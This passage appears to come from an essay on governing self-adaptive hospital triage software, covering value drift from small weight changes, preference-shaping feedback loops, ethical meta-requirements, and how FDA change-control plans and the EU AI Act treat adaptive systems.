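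A series of small changes can also reverse a decision. Suppose the desk scores 0.80 for speed and 0.40 for privacy, and the booth scores the reverse. With the board's approved weights of 0.45 for speed and 0.55 for privacy, the booth wins by 0.62 to 0.58. If the software then moves 0.01 of weight from privacy to speed each week, the desk wins by the same margin after ten weeks. A rule that required approval only for changes of more than 0.02 would not have prevented this, because each change was too small. The hospital therefore needs to limit the total distance from the approved weights as well as the size of each change.

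### When a system shapes the preferences it follows

Self-adaptive systems influence the people whose preferences they monitor. Autili and colleagues observe that such systems "actively shape human behavior". They ask, but do not answer, how a system could update its ethical requirements from people's feedback without enabling manipulation.

The problem can arise even if nobody intends to manipulate anyone. Suppose 30% of patients always choose the desk, 30% always choose the booth, and 40% take whichever option the screen offers first. The software first offers whichever option most patients chose the week before.

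| Option offered first | Patients who choose the desk | Patients who choose the booth | Offered first next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booth | 30% | 70% | Booth |
| Desk | 70% | 30% | Desk |

In January the screen offers the booth first, as the board wanted, and 70% of patients take it. During a flu outbreak in February, staff put the desk first for a week to shorten the queue. Then 70% take the desk, so the software keeps offering it first, and patients' choices in later weeks seem to confirm that they prefer it. The emergency measure has become permanent, and the software now gives speed more weight, although no patient's values have changed.

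The hospital could detect this by showing some patients the options in random order. It would find that the order determines what 40% of them choose, which is a reason not to treat their choices as a considered view about privacy.

Random ordering would not detect slower effects. After several years of answering questions at an open desk, patients may stop expecting privacy in a hospital, and most may then choose the desk whichever option is offered first. Their recorded choices would not show whether they had changed their minds for good reasons or had merely got used to less privacy. The hospital could learn more by asking them why they chose the desk, or by comparing them with patients at a similar hospital that had kept offering the booth first. But if patients sincerely prefer the desk, it would be odd to override them for the sake of values they no longer hold. The stronger complaint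 is that the software changed their expectations before anyone had decided that it should.

European law sets an outer limit. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the EU's main AI law, lists harmful AI-based manipulation and deception among the practices banned since February 2025. The ban might apply to software that frightened patients into giving up the booth, but it seems unlikely to apply to the order of two buttons, since nobody chose that order to influence anyone.

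### Is it enough to stay within hard ethics?

A simpler proposal from engineers is to let the system adapt freely as long as it stays within hard ethics, a limit that Autili and colleagues call an envelope. This limit rules out the worst changes, and where it comes from law made by a democratic legislature, it has a better claim to authority than any limit a supplier could write.

However, a limit on what is permissible does not settle who may choose among the permitted options. A decorator should still ask before choosing a colour for your kitchen, even though every colour is legal. Similarly, the desk and the booth may both be lawful, but the board still had the authority to choose between them.

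The exact limit is also hard to define. Legislators and courts make the law, but designers have to turn it into conditions that software can check. In many countries, the interpreter rule could count as unlawful discrimination unless the hospital can justify it, and no sensor can measure whether a justification is good enough. If the designers leave this question out of the software's rules, the software will treat the interpreter rule as lawful.

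Boltz and colleagues want the Mediator, the part of their architecture that checks compliance, to adapt when the law changes. This may work for a new limit on how long a hospital can store data. But if the new law requires hospitals to treat patients "with dignity", lawyers and the public have to work out what that means before software can apply it.

Gaps in the rules create a further risk. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* treats a robot as acting ethically whenever its situation triggers none of its ethical rules. This works only if the rules cover everything relevant, and the paper notes that a robot with incomplete rules can end up in an unacceptable state from which it cannot recover. Assuming the rules are complete becomes less safe as a system adapts, because its new behaviour may create situations that the rule-writers did not foresee. In this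 design, people, rather than the robot, revise the ethical rules.

The proposal deliberately lets society's law override community norms when the two conflict directly, and this is often right. If a community's norm gave husbands a veto over their wives' medical examinations, a hospital would be right to follow a law that let the women decide. The law can also protect community norms, for instance by guaranteeing patients a questionnaire in Welsh.

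Communities are more vulnerable where no law protects their norms, because the software may then usually treat those norms as soft ethics and trade them against other aims. Welsh speakers might lose their questionnaire through many small adjustments without anyone deciding to drop it, which could not happen if the law required it. Designers could reduce this imbalance by preventing the software from trading away some community norms, even where the law doesn't require this protection. For example, the software might need the elected town council's consent to remove Welsh. The council could still agree to remove it, but residents would know who was responsible.

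### Rules for changing the rules

Autili and colleagues suggest that designers write ethical meta-requirements instead of trying to specify all of a system's ethical behaviour in advance. Meta-requirements fix how the system acquires, represents, updates and enforces people's ethical preferences while it runs. They would cover, for example, how the system uses feedback, how it detects conflicts, and how strictly ethics limits its decisions. The preferences themselves would fill what Autili and colleagues call "empty slots" in the design. Similarly, a constitution can set out how to pass laws without listing them all.

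For the triage software, the meta-requirements might be:

- The weight on speed must stay between 0.40 and 0.48.
- When the software estimates how much patients value privacy, it may use only choices they made when the options appeared in random order.
- It may not make a change that it expects to lengthen any listed group's average wait by more than five minutes.
- It must announce every change, record the reasons and keep the previous settings ready for use.
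- It may not alter any of these requirements.

The limit on the weight would let the software respond to patients without reversing the board's preference for the booth, since the desk wins only when the weight on speed exceeds 0.50. The restriction on evidence would have stopped the flu measure from changing the weights. The five-minute limit would have blocked the interpreter rule, which added half an hour.

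Meta-requirements can make adaptation more legitimate because people can debate and approve the procedure for making changes, even if they can't approve every change. But people agree to a procedure more easily when they don't know what they will lose under it. Most respondents to Ofqual's consultation supported its approach to grading, but the results still caused protests. Before asking patients for approval, a hospital should therefore simulate how the software might change over a year and tell them which patients would wait longer. Some results will still be unexpected, so people also need a way to withdraw their approval.

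Setting the limits also requires value judgements, because someone has to decide whether five minutes is acceptable and which groups to list. If the list included patients who need interpreters but not those who read slowly, the software could shift the burden to slow readers without breaking a rule. To check the limit, the hospital would have to record who belongs to each group, which some patients may not want.

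Autili and colleagues present meta-requirements as part of a research agenda, not as a finished method. They also want the system to record the preferences, constraints and circumstances behind each adaptation, so that regulators and the people affected can inspect them. Such records would help an auditor find the interpreter rule, but they wouldn't help the woman in the waiting room unless somebody told her about it.

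### What regulators approve in advance

Regulators of medical software already have to decide when a changed product needs a new approval. In the United States, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices to plan changes. A plan should have three parts:

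1. a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make;
2. the method for developing, testing and introducing them;
3. an assessment of their impact.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the application to sell the device. If it accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described without a new application for each. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that such guidance does not create legally enforceable duties.

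The European Union's AI Act has a similar arrangement for high-risk systems, such as software used in recruitment or medical devices. These systems must be assessed for conformity with the Act's requirements, and assessed again after any substantial modification. CERRE, a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains the term in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned for in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

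Systems that continue to learn are an exception. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, in wording that predates amendments made in 2026, a change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and included it in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that such changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, lists a new operating system as a change that may require a new assessment. A hospital might therefore need a new assessment if it replaced its operating system, but not if the software adjusted the weight given to speed within a range the provider had documented.

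These requirements do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives recruitment as an example of the first group and medical devices as an example of the second, and reports that the amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026. The date for a triage system will depend on which route makes it high-risk.

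The Act applies to a system already in service before the relevant date only if the system's design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If software at a private hospital kept changing its own weights after 2028, lawyers might have to decide whether its design had changed significantly.

### Do these plans cover changes in values?

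The monitor correction fits both schemes well. The manufacturer can say in advance that the software will correct faulty readings, explain how it will test the corrections, and estimate the risks.

The shift towards speed fits less well. The FDA's stated aim is reasonable assurance that devices are safe and effective. The desk and the booth may both be safe and effective, so that standard would not show which of them patients should get. The AI Act also aims to protect fundamental rights, which could include privacy. But CERRE treats as unsettled a closely similar case, in which a personnel department uses the vendor's controls to change the weights that rank job applicants. This may alter the system's risks even though nobody has changed its code or training data. When CERRE published its report in June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modifications.

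The interpreter rule would be more likely to require a new assessment. CERRE suggests that the guidelines should cover changes that significantly affect bias. A rule that makes people who speak little English wait half an hour longer might therefore need a new assessment, unless the original one had foreseen the change and the risk remained within the documented limits.

Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly. CERRE calls the scope of the first assessment a strategic choice, since it affects who will have to reassess the system later. A provider that listed "any adjustment of priorities that reduces average waiting time" could try to claim that it had planned the interpreter rule from the start. For most uses listed in Annex III, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body, so it might be the only organisation that has considered the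 range of permissible weights. The FDA, by contrast, reviews a plan before accepting it.

Approving each system separately can also miss problems that arise when systems work together. CERRE describes a hospital in which one program estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first program's provider makes it more accurate for elderly patients by updating it under a plan declared in advance. But nobody has tested the ward alarm with the new estimates, and it may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. The monitor correction could cause a similar problem if other software in the hospital had been compensating for the faulty readings.

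Under both schemes, providers can show that a change is safe enough to make without another application, but they don't have to ask the patients who would lose privacy or wait longer whether they accept the trade-off. Regulators could require this, for instance by making providers list every weight that affects who waits and name the public body that approved each weight's range.

### Proceed, notify, refer or stop

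A system that asked about everything would be useless, and one that never asked would gradually take decisions away from the people entitled to make them. These arguments support different responses to different changes:

| Response | When it is appropriate | Triage example |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed and record | The change serves an approved aim better and overrides nobody's valid claim | Correcting a faulty monitor |
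| Proceed and notify | The change stays within an approved range, and people who dislike it can easily avoid its effects | Moving the weight on speed from 0.45 to 0.46, with the booth still available |
| Refer to people | The change moves a burden between groups, leaves the approved range, or relies on preferences the system may have shaped | Making patients who need interpreters wait longer |
| Stop | The change may be unlawful, or could do serious harm before anyone reversed it | Assessing patients without the interpreter they need |

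The monitor correction will move some patients down the queue, but they had no valid claim to a place based on a false reading. The software should still check whether the correction is accurate for all patients. Blood-pressure cuffs that are too small tend to give high readings. If the monitor was wrong only for patients with large arms, subtracting ten points from every reading would make slim patients' blood pressure look too low. A change that seemed purely technical would shift a burden from one group to another.

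The correction for women's chest pain is harder to classify. It moves a burden between groups, because some men will wait longer. But the board had already decided to treat the most urgent patients first, and the correction helps the software do that. If the evidence is strong, the software should make the change immediately, tell the clinicians, and have them review it within days. The interpreter rule can't be justified this way, because the patients it delays are just as urgent as those it puts ahead of them.

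If the system refers the interpreter rule to people, they might also find a better option. A manager who learned that interpreters slow down the queue could pay for a telephone interpreting service, which the software could not do by changing weights. If there was no money for one, the board would have to decide whether shorter waits for 90 patients justified longer waits for 10. It should hear from patients who need interpreters before it votes.

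The software could shift towards speed with only a notice if the shift were small and patients' choices reliably showed what they wanted. Here, the choices depended on the order of the buttons, so the software should refer the change to the board, with the results of showing the options in random order.

"Stop" can mean that the software stops adapting and returns to the last settings people approved, or that the hospital switches it off. Returning to approved settings is usually better in an emergency department, because switching off the software sends everyone to the nurses' queue, where urgent patients may wait longer. But if the approved settings are dangerous, as with women's chest pain, nurses may have to take over until someone corrects the settings.

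Referral works only if somebody responds. The rehabilitation robot in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* gently tries to wake a patient who is asleep at mealtime, and alerts a nurse if the patient is not awake within five minutes. If a patient with low blood sugar asks for food between meals, the robot provides an approved snack at once and informs the nurse. These rules concern single decisions, but changes to the rules need similar deadlines and defaults. The system should also limit how many changes it refers, since a manager who receives forty requests a day will probably start approving them without reading them.

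If nobody responds in time, the software should normally keep the approved settings. Emergencies need an exception, because settings that suit an ordinary day may lead to deaths after a coach crash. The board could approve emergency priorities in advance and let the software switch to them immediately, provided they expire after twelve hours unless a named person renews them. Urgency is a reason to start a change without waiting for approval, but not to continue it indefinitely. With an expiry date, the flu measure would have ended after a week, and the screen would have gone back to offering the booth first.
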